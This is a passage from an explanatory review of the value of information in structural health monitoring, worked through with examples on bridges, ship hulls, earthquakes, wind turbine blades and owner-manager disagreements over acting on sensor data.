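The researchers simulated 1,000 random histories of damage. For each one, they calculated the life-cycle cost with inspections alone and with monitoring, then averaged the differences. Without monitoring, an inspector visits every five years and whenever the predicted failure rate reaches 5 in 10,000 a year. The owner repairs the pier when the rate reaches 1 in 1,000. Those limits gave the lowest expected cost for an owner who relies on inspections. With monitoring, the owner keeps the same limits but stops the five-yearly inspections.

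The study covers four situations. The last column of the table converts each value into the constant yearly payment over 50 years that would be worth the same today. The paper does not give these payments, but they follow from its discount rate.

| Situation | Value of monitoring (€) | Equivalent yearly payment (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone notices a shock, such as a flood, and an inspector comes at once | 111,000 | 3,500 |
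| Nobody notices the shock, for example when a bearing fails | 142,000 | 4,500 |
| The inspector can come only a week after a flood, and a bridge without sensors closes until then | 1,340,000 | 42,600 |
| As in the first row, but the authorities require repair at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 a year | 77,000 | 2,500 |

None of these values includes the price of the monitoring system. The paper gives no margins of error. In the case with closures, chance differences in the number of floods alone would produce a standard error of about €31,000.

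### Savings from dropped inspections

The paper does not divide the values into savings on inspections, repairs and failures, but its inputs make a rough breakdown possible. An inspection every five years from year 5 to year 45 makes nine inspections. Discounted at 2%, they cost

20,000 × (1.02⁻⁵ + 1.02⁻¹⁰ + … + 1.02⁻⁴⁵) ≈ €113,000

This is slightly more than the total value of monitoring when everyone notices the shocks, which is €111,000, so the sensors' other effects on inspections, repairs and failures almost cancel out on average.

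Two of the simulated histories confirm this. In one, no shock occurs and the owner never needs to repair the pier. Kamariotis and colleagues report a saving of €113,000, exactly the cost of the nine inspections. In the other, shocks hit the bridge in years 26 and 31, and the owner repairs it in year 36 with or without sensors. The reported saving is €60,200, and doing seven inspections instead of eleven saves about €61,000, so the saving again comes almost entirely from inspection fees.

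An owner could save the same fees by cancelling the inspections and installing nothing. The sensors are valuable because they keep the risk of failure from rising when the inspections stop. The result is therefore sensitive to how many inspections the bridge needed. The researchers chose a five-year interval because it is common practice in many countries, and did not optimise it. If an inspection every ten years would do as well, the owner would have only four inspections to cancel, worth about €50,000.

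Sensors are worth more when nobody notices a shock. If both shocks in the same history go unnoticed, an owner who relies on inspections underestimates the damage and repairs the pier in year 38, two years later than the owner with sensors. The reported saving from sensors is €114,000. Fewer inspections save about €80,000 and paying for the repair earlier costs about €11,000, so a lower risk of failure must account for about €45,000. Averaged over all 1,000 histories, sensors are worth €31,000 more than when everyone notices the shocks.

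### Savings from avoided closures

The value of €1.34 million depends almost entirely on the cost of closing the bridge. Kamariotis and colleagues assume €150,000 a day, based on published figures of up to $200,000 a day for an American road bridge and £165,000 a day for a British railway bridge. A week's closure therefore costs €1.05 million. With 0.04 shocks a year, the expected discounted cost of closures over 50 years is

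0.04 × 1,050,000 × (1.02⁻¹ + 1.02⁻² + … + 1.02⁻⁵⁰) ≈ €1.32 million

With monitoring, the owner closes the bridge only if the sensor data indicate a failure rate above 5 in 10,000 a year. If the other savings are the same as with an immediate inspection, avoided closures are worth about €1.23 million. Under that assumption, the owner would use the sensor data to keep the bridge open after roughly nine floods in ten.

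This saving exists only if an owner without sensors would close the bridge every time. With the study's costs, closing for a week is worthwhile only if the probability of failure that week exceeds 1.05/50, or 2.1%. Even if a flood raised the failure rate to 10% a year, the expected loss from a week of normal traffic would be about €96,000, less than a tenth of the cost of closure. So an owner who minimised expected cost would keep the bridge open without sensors, and monitoring could not save the €1.05 million.

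Yet authorities close bridges after floods, regardless of what an expected-cost calculation might recommend. Giordano and Limongelli (2022), in *The Benefit of Informed Risk-Based Management of Civil Infrastructures*, compared decision scenarios for bridges exposed to scour and earthquakes, and found that the choice of scenario can change the value of monitoring enormously. They warn that an analyst may underestimate this value by assuming that owners weigh risks and costs when in practice they don't. Monitoring was particularly valuable when it prevented a poor emergency decision.

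Either reference case can be legitimate, depending on how the owner would manage the bridge without sensors. If the owner would close it after every flood unless there are sensor data, €1.34 million is the relevant figure. If the owner could change the closure rule, most of that saving is available without buying sensors. An analyst should calculate the cost of a better rule without monitoring before crediting the whole saving to the monitoring system.

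### The repair limit set by the authorities

Under the strict repair limit, the best limit for ordering an extra inspection falls to 7 in a million a year. In the other three cases monitoring replaces the routine inspections, but for this case the paper lists a five-year inspection interval both with and without monitoring. The interval listed with monitoring may be a misprint.

The difference matters to an owner who has to keep doing routine inspections. If the printed interval is correct, €77,000 is the only one of the four values that doesn't depend on dropping them. If the interval is a misprint, the owner again saves up to €113,000 by dropping them but loses about €36,000 elsewhere, perhaps because the strict limit triggers more extra inspections.

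### Reasons the bridge values could be too high or too low

Kamariotis and colleagues call their values upper limits partly because they leave out sensor failure and model error. They also call the values upper limits because they assume that the owner trusts the system enough to give up every routine inspection, an assumption they consider unrealistic.

Two other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The bridge has only one deteriorating part, although the same accelerometers might detect damage elsewhere. The owner with monitoring uses inspection limits that the researchers optimised for an owner without monitoring, because finding the best limits for the monitored bridge would have taken too much computation. In the history with two noticed shocks, this owner orders an inspection every year from year 32 to year 36, at a discounted cost of about €51,000. The researchers cite these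 inspections as evidence that the limits are not optimal for a monitored bridge.

The unoptimised five-year interval, which they do not list, also raises the value. In the earlier formula for imperfect policies, the interval adds to the error e₀ in the reference case, and the borrowed limits add to the error e₁ in the monitored case. Nobody has calculated either error for this bridge, so calling the values upper limits is reasonable but not proven.

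### The whole-life price of the sensors

The owner still has to subtract the system's whole-life cost from these values. In *Quantifying the value of SHM for emergency management of bridges* (Omenzetter, Yazgan and colleagues, 2017), this cost includes design, installation, maintenance, data analysis, eventual removal and the work of making the results part of the emergency procedure.

Replacement alone can use up the benefit. Suppose a system for the two-span bridge costs €40,000 to buy and install, and has to be replaced every 15 years. Its discounted cost over 50 years is

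40,000 × (1 + 1.02⁻¹⁵ + 1.02⁻³⁰ + 1.02⁻⁴⁵) ≈ €108,000

A value of €111,000 leaves about €3,000 for 50 years of maintenance and data analysis, or less than €100 a year. If monitoring avoids closures, the same system easily pays for itself. The owner therefore needs to work out what would happen after a flood before asking for a more precise estimate of the sensors' accuracy.

### Corrosion in a ship's hull

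Ship owners have even less freedom to drop inspections. Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships, require hull surveys at intervals of one, three and five years. Some of the worst corrosion occurs in the ballast tanks at the bottom of the hull, which surveyors usually see only every five years, when the ship is in dry dock.

Silionis and Anyfantis (2025), in *Value of Information-based assessment of strain-based thickness loss monitoring*, examined whether strain sensors could track this corrosion between surveys. They used a computer model of part of a 174-metre product carrier, a tanker for refined oil products. Six sensors measure how much the inner bottom stretches under the weight of the cargo and the pressure of the water. As corrosion thins the plates, the same load stretches them more.

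The plates are 14 millimetres thick, and corrosion starts in year 10, when the protective coating fails. After t years of corrosion, the loss of thickness in millimetres is

loss = γ / (α + β · exp(−t))

The ratio γ/α sets the final loss, and β delays the start. All three parameters vary randomly between simulated ships. At their average values, the loss is 0.15 millimetres after two years, 0.61 after five and 0.73 after eight, when the analysis ends.

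Silionis and Anyfantis simulated 1,000 corrosion histories and compared four ways of collecting data:

- a single inspection in year 15, with 50 direct measurements of thickness;
- 50 strain readings every three months, which the owner uses to estimate the thickness separately each time;
- 50 strain readings every three months, which the owner uses to update the corrosion formula;
- one strain reading every three months, also used to update the formula.

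They had no real prices, so they expressed every cost as a fraction of the largest possible loss, which is the cost of not repairing plates that are certain to have passed a chosen limit of thickness loss. The system that takes one reading at a time costs 0.1 to install and 1% of that per year to maintain. The other two systems cost 10% more to install and two or five times as much to maintain.

For an owner deciding whether to repair a hull, monitoring was worth the most at intermediate limits of thickness loss. Almost every hull soon passes a very low limit and hardly any reaches a very high one, so in both cases the owner needs little data to decide. At equal prices, the three monitoring systems were worth almost the same. With the assumed prices, the single reading every three months was the best choice because the other 49 readings cost more than the value they added.

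It also beat the single inspection in most of the cases tested, especially when inspections were expensive. Silionis and Anyfantis caution that this result depends on the inspection date. Year 15 is a favorable time to inspect because, at average values, 84% of the eight-year loss has already occurred. An inspection in year 10 would have found nothing.

A ship owner still cannot tell from this comparison what sensors would add to the compulsory surveys, because Silionis and Anyfantis value the inspection and each monitoring system separately against having no data, and never combine the two. They also compare the options by net savings per unit of cost, which can favour a cheap option with a small net value, as with the cruder alarm for the girder.

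Two details of the calculation raise doubts about the size of the benefit. The first is the pair of numbers that defines the cost of repair: 0.33 for the cost of a needless repair and 0.2 for the probability above which the owner repairs. With these values, the paper's formula gives a cost of −0.32 for repairing plates that have certainly passed the limit, on a scale that should run from 0 to 1. Exchanging the two numbers gives a plausible cost of 0.59, so the paper may have printed them in the wrong order. Its other pair of numbers has the same problem.

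The other detail is more serious. To find the probability P that the plates have passed the limit by a given date, Silionis and Anyfantis combine the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for all the dates so far:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

This formula treats the dates as independent, but without repair, a hull that is over the corrosion limit in one quarter is still over it in the next. If 10% of hulls are over the limit on each of four dates, they are the same 10%, yet the formula gives 34%. Accurate monitoring removes most of this error, because the probability for each hull is then close to 0 or 1 and the average stays near 10%. An owner who never repaired anything would appear to reduce the expected cost on the fourth date from 0.34 to 0.10 by installing sensors. This breaks the rule that the present probability must equal the average of the probabilities expected after monitoring,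 and it probably overstates the value of monitoring.

The treatment of time also favours monitoring. Silionis and Anyfantis increase future costs by 2% a year for inflation and do not discount them. A saving of 1 after eight years then counts as 1.17, whereas discounting at 2% would reduce it to 0.85. The owner pays for installation at the start, so this choice makes later savings look larger relative to the installation cost.

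The study leaves out sensor failures and the effect of a repair on later corrosion. The researchers also could not check their model against strains from a real ship, because no such data are public. They expect the ranking of the systems to stay the same under moderate errors in the model, which is plausible for the three that use the same sensors. The ranking of monitoring against inspection is less secure, because it depends on assumed prices and a single inspection date.

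### Buildings and bridges after an earthquake

After a strong earthquake, a building's owner has to decide within hours whether people can stay inside, often long before an inspector arrives. Aftershocks may bring down a weakened building, but evacuating a sound one can mean weeks of lost business. Accelerometers can help by showing how far each floor moved relative to the one below.

*Impact of Decision Scenarios on the Value of Seismic Structural Health Monitoring* (Giordano and Limongelli, 2023) calculates the value of a monitoring system for an example building in an earthquake zone. The value was particularly high when the data prevented an unnecessary evacuation. For road bridges, *The value of structural health monitoring in seismic emergency management of bridges* (Giordano and Limongelli, 2022) finds that monitoring is worth most when keeping the bridge open and closing it have similar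 expected costs. The value peaks in the same way at the girder's repair threshold.

An example with invented figures shows how the two results fit together. Suppose a collapse would cost €400 million, mostly for the lives of 200 occupants, and an evacuation would cost €3 million. The probability of collapse in an aftershock is 0.1% if the building is sound and 5% if it is damaged. Staying inside therefore has an expected cost of €0.4 million in a sound building and €20 million in a damaged one.

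| Probability of damage | Best action without sensors | Expected cost (€ million) | Expected cost with perfect sensors (€ million) | Value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stay | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 13% | Either, at about the same cost | 2.95 | 0.74 | 2.21 |
| 20% | Evacuate | 3.00 | 0.92 | 2.08 |

If the probability of damage is 20%, the owner would evacuate without monitoring, so the value of monitoring comes entirely from avoiding needless evacuations of the four buildings in five that are undamaged. If the probability is 2%, people would stay without monitoring, so the value comes from evacuating the few buildings that are damaged.

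These values are for one earthquake, and the owner has to buy the sensors without knowing whether it will happen. If an earthquake that leads to the 20% case occurs on average once in 200 years, the €2.08 million becomes an expected value of about €327,000 over 50 years, discounted at 2% a year. The system must also be working on the day of the earthquake, perhaps after decades without being needed.

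Omenzetter and colleagues extend the decision tree to include a main earthquake followed by an aftershock. After each, the authority can leave a bridge open, restrict traffic or close it. Closing a usable bridge can delay ambulances, so a false alarm may lead to deaths as well as financial losses. The tree also lets the authority wait until after the main earthquake to install sensors, which would then monitor a weakened bridge during the aftershocks. Waiting avoids decades of sensor maintenance but leaves no baseline readings from before the damage.

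### Wind turbine blades

The analyses of the two-span bridge and the ship use only simulated readings. In *Quantifying the value of SHM for wind turbine blades*, Nielsen, Tcherniak and Ulriksen (2018) took their sensor error rates from a working turbine, a 225-kilowatt Vestas V27. They fitted one blade with 16 accelerometers and a device that struck it every five minutes, and recorded about 25,000 strikes in changing weather over 104 days from November 2014. During the test they made a 15-centimetre opening in the blade's rear edge, extended it to 30 and then 45 centimetres, and finally repaired it.

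Software compared the vibrations after each strike with those of the healthy blade and calculated a damage index. Because the researchers knew when the blade was damaged, they could count missed damage and false alarms directly. They did this for three arrangements of sensors and a range of alarm levels.

They then applied these error rates to a model of an 8-megawatt offshore turbine, whose blades are expensive to reach and sometimes inaccessible in bad weather. A company that services offshore turbines supplied the costs. The model has six categories of defect, from a minor crack to the loss of the blade, with monthly probabilities of moving from each to the next. A blade in the model takes about 30 months on average to go from its first minor crack to complete failure. Regular inspections therefore have a good chance of finding a defect in time, which limits how much sensors can add.

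Nielsen and colleagues compared the reference case, inspection at regular intervals, with two ways of using the sensors. In one, the owner orders an inspection whenever the damage index exceeds a fixed level. In the other, the owner uses all the readings so far to update the probability of failure and orders an inspection when that probability is too high. Updating the probability gave a much higher value with the least reliable sensors, but the two methods gave similar values with the most reliable ones.

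The number of readings explains the difference. With one strike every five minutes and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an owner who responded to every reading would face about three false alarms a day. Combining readings lets the owner ignore an isolated false alarm. A reliable system leaves fewer errors to correct. The researchers' later journal paper, *A case study on risk-based maintenance of wind turbine blades* (2021), likewise found that the benefit depends heavily on the system's reliability and on how the owner uses its readings to plan inspections and maintenance.

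To use the measured error rates, Nielsen and colleagues had to assume that a system on an 8-megawatt turbine would perform as well as one on a turbine less than a thirtieth as powerful. They also matched the three openings to the three mildest defect categories, so they had no measurements for the severe defects that come just before a blade fails.

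## Owners and operators who do not act as the analysis assumes

In the calculations so far, a simulated owner follows the chosen maintenance rule exactly. For a real structure, there may be no agreed rule, the authorities may impose a different one, or the person who acts on the data may have different priorities from the person who paid for the sensors. Any of these can change the value of monitoring even if the sensors work perfectly.

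### Responses that nobody has decided in advance

Straub and colleagues report that managers often find it difficult to say beforehand how they will use monitoring results. Few have a written rule to start from. In their 2024 position paper, Kamariotis and colleagues say that many structures are managed with ad hoc use of data, and that operators rarely optimise a maintenance strategy formally. The important reading may also arrive decades later, when new technology has changed the options.

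If a manager says only "we would look into it", the analyst cannot calculate a value. The table shows four possible responses to the original girder alarm, assuming as before that unrepaired damage costs 40 a year for ten years.

| Response to an alarm | Expected cost | Value of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 5 for a test that reveals the true condition, and repair if there is damage | 9.4 | 30.6 |
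| Repair at once | 13 | 27 |
| Repair a year later, when there is money in the budget | 16.6 | 23.4 |
| File the report and do nothing | 40 | 0 |

At a price of 25, the system is worth buying only if the manager would respond in one of the first two ways.

Even a manager with a clear rule may not apply it mechanically. Experienced engineers often interpret the readings, and Straub and colleagues note that these engineers combine the readings with other information, such as what they saw on a visit or what they know about the quality of the contractor's work. Such information is hard to model before anyone has it.

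An engineer's judgment can raise or lower the alarm's value. If an engineer reviews every alarm and dismisses half of the false ones, the value rises from 27 to 29.25, not counting the engineer's time. If the engineer also dismisses one in ten of the true alarms, the value falls to 26.1, because a missed crack costs far more than a needless repair.

Operators may also stop responding to alarms. Kamariotis and colleagues warn that too many false alarms will undermine trust in a system, and half of the girder's alarms are false. If the operator ignores some alarms, regardless of whether they are true, the system's value falls in proportion to the share ignored. At a price of 15, the system is worth buying only if the operator acts on at least 56% of the alarms.

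### Inspections that have to continue

Codes typically require bridge inspections at fixed intervals, such as every two or three years. Kamariotis and colleagues point out that owners can seldom depart from such rules where safety is concerned. Monitoring therefore cannot reduce inspection costs unless the authorities issue new guidelines that allow for it. Owners have more freedom over serviceability, meaning whether a structure is fit for normal use, so monitoring may be easier to introduce there. Practice also varies between countries and industries. Wind turbine operators, for example, already base some maintenance on measured performance.

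An owner who must keep the inspections loses the savings from dropping them, which made up much of the value of monitoring the two-span bridge. In the girder example with an inspector, the alarm is worth 14.5 if the owner can cancel the inspection and 11.25 if not. At a price of 13, the alarm is therefore worth buying only if the owner can cancel the inspection. The analyst can usually check this with a telephone call, which is much easier than improving the sensor model.

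### When one person buys the system and another uses it

In a large organisation, the person who decides whether to buy sensors is often not the one who decides what to do about the readings. Bolognani and colleagues call the first the owner and the second the manager. They define the conditional value of information as the value of the data to the owner, given that the manager will choose the actions:

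Conditional VoI = E[C(m₀, X)] − E over Z of E[C(m(Z), X) given Z]

C is the owner's cost, and m₀ and m(Z) are the actions the manager would take without data and after seeing the data Z. In the ordinary formula, the owner chooses the cheapest action in both terms, whereas here the manager chooses the action and the owner bears its cost.

Two rational people can respond differently to the same reading. They may have different priors, interpret the data differently or expect different outcomes. They may also agree on these but differ in their attitude to risk, the case Bolognani and colleagues study. In *The conditional Value of Information of SHM*, a 2018 conference version of the study, Tonelli, Verzobio and colleagues explain why attitudes to risk are likely to differ. An owner of many structures tends to be risk-neutral, but a manager responsible for a single bridge tends to be risk-averse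 because they could lose everything in their charge.

The example is the Streicker Bridge, a footbridge over a busy road at Princeton University. The bridge and its fibre-optic sensors are real, but the owner, the manager and the decision are fictional. In the scenario, a lorry has hit the arch that supports the deck, and the probability of serious damage is 30%. Closing the bridge and the road for a month would cost $139,800. If the bridge is damaged and stays open, it will fail, at a cost of $881,600.

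The manager looks at the change in strain at the middle of the bridge, measured in microstrain (millionths of the original length). If the bridge is undamaged, the reading has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 300. If it is damaged, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 600.

The owner is risk-neutral, while the manager regards a failure as twice as bad as the owner does. Without data, both would close the bridge. With data, the owner would close it if the reading was above 310 microstrain, and the manager would close it above 170. The sensors would be worth $55,200 to the owner if the owner made the decisions. They are worth only $51,300 when the manager decides, because the manager will close the bridge at readings between 170 and 310 microstrain, when the owner would keep it open.

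A difference of opinion can also make the sensors more valuable. If the probability of damage is 10%, the owner would keep the bridge open without data, but the manager would still close it. The sensors are then worth $103,700 to the owner, about twice as much as if the owner made the decisions, because most readings lead the manager to keep the bridge open.

A simple formula covers both cases:

conditional value = value if the owner decided + d₀ − d₁

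Here d₀ is the extra cost to the owner when the manager chooses without data, and d₁ is the extra cost when the manager chooses with data. The formula has the same structure as the earlier one for imperfect policies. The table applies it to three cases that Bolognani and colleagues calculate, with values in thousands of dollars. They do not give the 12.5 in the last row, but it follows from their inputs.

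| Probability of damage | Manager | Value if the owner decided | d₀ | d₁ | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Risk-averse | 55.2 | 0 | 3.9 | 51.3 |
| 10% | Risk-averse | 53.2 | 51.6 | 1.2 | 103.7 |
| 55% | Risk-seeking | 12.5 | 0 | 23.1 | −10.6 |

In the second row, the owner could save the 51.6 without buying anything by getting the manager to agree to keep the bridge open. An analyst who credits the whole 103.7 to the sensors makes the same mistake as one who credits them with the savings from replacing a wasteful closure rule.

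### How the value can become negative

In the last row, the sensors make the owner worse off even if they are free. The second supplier's weak alarm for the girder shows how this can happen. It goes off with probability 0.5 if the girder is damaged and 0.4 if it is undamaged, and it was worth nothing to an owner with a repair threshold of 0.125.

Suppose an operator makes the repair decisions and is slightly more cautious than the owner, repairing whenever the probability of damage is above 0.11. Without data, the probability is 0.10, so the operator leaves the girder alone, as the owner would. An alarm raises the probability to 0.122, and the operator repairs the girder although the owner would not. Among 100 such bridges, the alarm sounds on 41, and the repairs cost 2,050. The other 59 include five damaged girders, with an expected cost of 2,000. The average cost per bridge is 40.5, compared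 with 40 without the alarm, so the alarm is worth −0.5 to the owner.

This does not contradict the proof that the value of information cannot be negative, because the proof assumes that the same person values the data and acts on it. A threshold of 0.11 implies that the operator puts the cost of untreated damage at about 455, not 400. At that cost, the alarm is worth about 2.2 to the operator. The owner would rather ignore the alarm, but the operator is the one who responds to it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) identifies a similar condition for cautious decision-makers who use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Free information can harm them only if they have to act on it.

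The harm comes only from readings that put the probability of damage between the two thresholds. The original alarm moves the probability to either 0.5 or 0.012, where the owner and the operator would choose the same action, so it is worth 27 whichever of them decides.

In the Streicker Bridge case where monitoring has negative value for the owner, the manager is risk-seeking and regards a failure as only about twice as bad as a closure, although it costs six times as much. Without data, both the owner and the manager would close the bridge. With data, the owner would keep it open only if the reading was below 70 microstrain, but the manager would keep it open at readings up to 423 microstrain. The manager therefore keeps a damaged bridge open too often, and the owner's expected cost rises from $139,800 to about $150,400. Bolognani and colleagues describe the $10,600 difference as the amount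 the owner would pay to stop the manager from using the sensors.

In *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring*, Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) call the owner's expected loss from readings between the two thresholds the "loss for disagreement". They found that the conditional value is negative when this loss exceeds what the data would be worth if the owner made the decision.

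In one example, the monitoring system reports a damage index from 0 to 1. The likelihood of a reading increases linearly with the index if the structure is damaged and decreases linearly if it is not. The value of information becomes negative only if the manager's threshold is more than twice the owner's, so a moderate difference reduces the value without making it negative.

For the Streicker Bridge with a somewhat less risk-seeking manager, the value of the monitoring data was negative when the prior probability of damage was between 0.58 and 0.87, and was −$11,600 at 0.65. Above 0.87, hardly any reading would lead the manager to keep the bridge open, so the data can do little harm.

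Verzobio and colleagues conclude that the value can be negative only if the manager is more risk-seeking than the owner. This depends on their assumption that both would close the bridge without data, so a reading can only lead to keeping it open. With the weak alarm, neither person would repair the girder without data, so a reading can only prompt a repair, and the harm comes from an operator who is more cautious than the owner.

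### Regulators and co-owners

A regulation can have the same effect as a manager with a different threshold. Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, study owners who must keep a calculated quantity, such as the probability of failure, within a legal limit. If the limit reflects different economic priorities from the owner's, information can have a negative value for the owner.

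Suppose the law requires a repair whenever the probability of damage is above 0.11. With the weak alarm, the owner has to repair 41 girders in every 100, and the value is again −0.5. If the legal limit is 0.09 instead, an owner without data has to repair every girder, at a cost of 50. With the alarm, the probability falls to 0.085 when the alarm is silent, and the owner may leave the girder alone. This lowers the average cost to 40.5, so the alarm is worth 9.5, although it would be worthless without the law. An exemption from the rule would save the owner slightly more, 10, without any sensors.

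The limit is not necessarily too strict, because it may take into account deaths or traffic delays that the owner does not pay for. If so, monitoring that has negative value for the owner may still benefit the public.

Several owners can also share one system. Lin, Balcan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Avoidance in multi-agent systems*, give each component its own manager, who pays for its repairs and a share of the cost if the whole system fails. In a series system, which fails if any component does, repairing one component may be pointless unless the other managers repair theirs. There can then be two stable outcomes, in which either everybody repairs or nobody does. An inspection can leave a manager worse off if it moves the group from everybody repairing to nobody repairing.

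*Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) reports that, when two managers share a series system, an inspection has a non-negative expected value for each of them if they avoid the worse kind of outcome. Subsidising repairs can help them avoid it. If a bridge has a road authority on one side and a railway company on the other, the two may therefore need to agree on how to share repair costs before sensors are installed.

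### Attitudes to risk and errors of judgment

Chadha, Hu and Todd (2022), in *An alternative quantification of the value of information in structural health monitoring*, examined how the value of information varies with the engineer's attitude to risk. They modelled a gate of the Greenup lock on the Ohio River, which the US Army Corps of Engineers maintains. As such a gate wears, a gap opens between it and the wall, and murky water hides the gap. Strain gauges on the gate can indicate how long the gap is.

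The engineer can keep the lock running or shut it down for inspection and repair. Keeping a critically damaged gate in use costs $1 million. A shutdown costs from $150,000 for a gate in perfect condition to $400,000 for a critically damaged one. The table gives the savings over the gate's life, before subtracting the system's cost, for ten gauges in carefully chosen positions and for ten in random ones.

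| Engineer's attitude to risk | Savings with chosen positions ($) | Savings with random positions ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely risk-averse | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Moderately risk-averse | 86,300 | 85,900 |
| Neutral | 80,600 | 80,200 |
| Moderately risk-seeking | 94,000 | 12,000 |
| Extremely risk-seeking | 307,000 | 193,000 |

The extremely risk-averse engineer gains almost nothing from monitoring, probably because they would shut the lock so early that readings rarely change the decision. Chadha and colleagues conclude that a monitoring system for such an engineer has to be cheap.

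The rows are hard to compare because each gives costs as a different engineer perceives them, so the $307,000 is not what the Corps would save by employing an extreme risk-seeker. To find the conditional value for the Corps, the analyst would have to predict the engineer's actions from the engineer's perceived costs, then value those actions at the Corps' own costs. Chadha and colleagues also suggest another interpretation, in which the organisation itself chooses the attitude to risk, much as it would choose a safety factor. The savings in the row for that attitude are then measured on the organisation's own scale.

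An attitude to risk is a preference, but people also misjudge probabilities. They often forget how rare damage is when interpreting a reading. With the weak system, an operator who makes this mistake would put the chance of damage at 56% after an alarm and 45% after silence, instead of the true 12% and 8.5%. The operator would leave the girder alone without data but repair it after either reading, at a cost of 50 instead of 40, so the system's value to the owner is −10. With the original alarm, the same operator would put the chance of damage at 90% after an alarm and 10% after silence. These figures are also wrong but lead to the right actions, so the alarm is still worth 27. A system with clear-cut results is therefore a better choice when the owner doubts the operator's judgment.

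### Consequences that are hard to express in money

A bridge failure can cause deaths, long detours and carbon emissions as well as repair bills. Straub and colleagues recommend measuring each consequence in its own unit first, but a single figure for the value of information requires a common scale. If one action is more expensive and another leads to more deaths, neither can be ranked above the other until someone decides how to weigh money against lives. Straub and colleagues add that existing methods for decisions with several objectives do not yet provide a value of information.

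If the owner has already fixed a rule, the analyst can list its consequences separately. Among 100 of the road bridges, ten have a damaged girder, and one of those will fail if nobody repairs anything. If all the owners install the original alarm and repair whenever it sounds, they carry out 18 repairs and the expected number of failures falls to 0.1. At a price of 15 per system, they spend €2.4 million on systems and repairs to prevent 0.9 failures, or about €2.7 million per failure prevented.

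The owners can then ask whether preventing a failure is worth €2.67 million. If rebuilding and traffic delays account for €2 million of that, they must decide whether preventing the deaths and injuries from an average failure is worth the other €670,000. Many people would find that easier than putting an exact value on a life. The list does not show whether another rule would be better, and the 18 repairs also cause emissions.

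### Using the rules that people follow

One way to deal with these problems is to calculate the value of monitoring under the rule people actually follow. Kamariotis and colleagues recommend working with the operators to write down their current maintenance strategy, including preferences such as a strong dislike of unplanned closures. The analyst can then simulate this strategy and a few intermediate ones that combine the usual visual inspections with monitoring. The operators could adopt one of the intermediate strategies and rely more on the sensors if it works well in practice. Kamariotis and colleagues hope this will also win over managers who assume monitoring would require replacing their whole approach.

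A value calculated using the rule the owner actually follows may be lower than the value under the best policy, but the owner is more likely to obtain it. If it is low or negative, the owner knows to review the rule before deciding on sensors.

The owner and manager can also agree on a decision rule before buying the system. Verzobio and colleagues suggest that a strict standard or procedure could bring the manager's decisions into line with the owner's. For the Streicker Bridge, if the sensors were installed, such an agreement would be worth $3,900 with the risk-averse manager and $23,100 with the risk-seeking one (d₁ column). The second figure is more than the sensors would be worth to an owner who made all the decisions. Kamariotis and colleagues likewise say that operators need an explicit link between each indicator and the action to take.

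Under a strict rule, engineers cannot use what they learn on site. The owner could let them depart from it if they record their reasons, and could later use those records to check whether the engineers' judgment had improved the decisions.

Straub and colleagues propose collecting records of the decisions that owners have made with existing monitoring systems. Analysts could then estimate the probability of each response instead of assuming it. They cite a study by Sättele and colleagues that did this for natural-hazard warning systems. Doing the same for structures would take considerable effort, and owners would have to be willing to record and analyse their decisions systematically.

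If operators act on 75% of alarms, about 20 recorded alarms would usually be enough to show that the share is above the 56% needed to justify the price of 15. With an alarm on 18% of bridges, collecting that many would take about 110 bridges, which is too many for most owners but not for a national road agency. The records should also include what the operator had planned to do before each alarm, because a repair that was already scheduled adds nothing to the value of the system.
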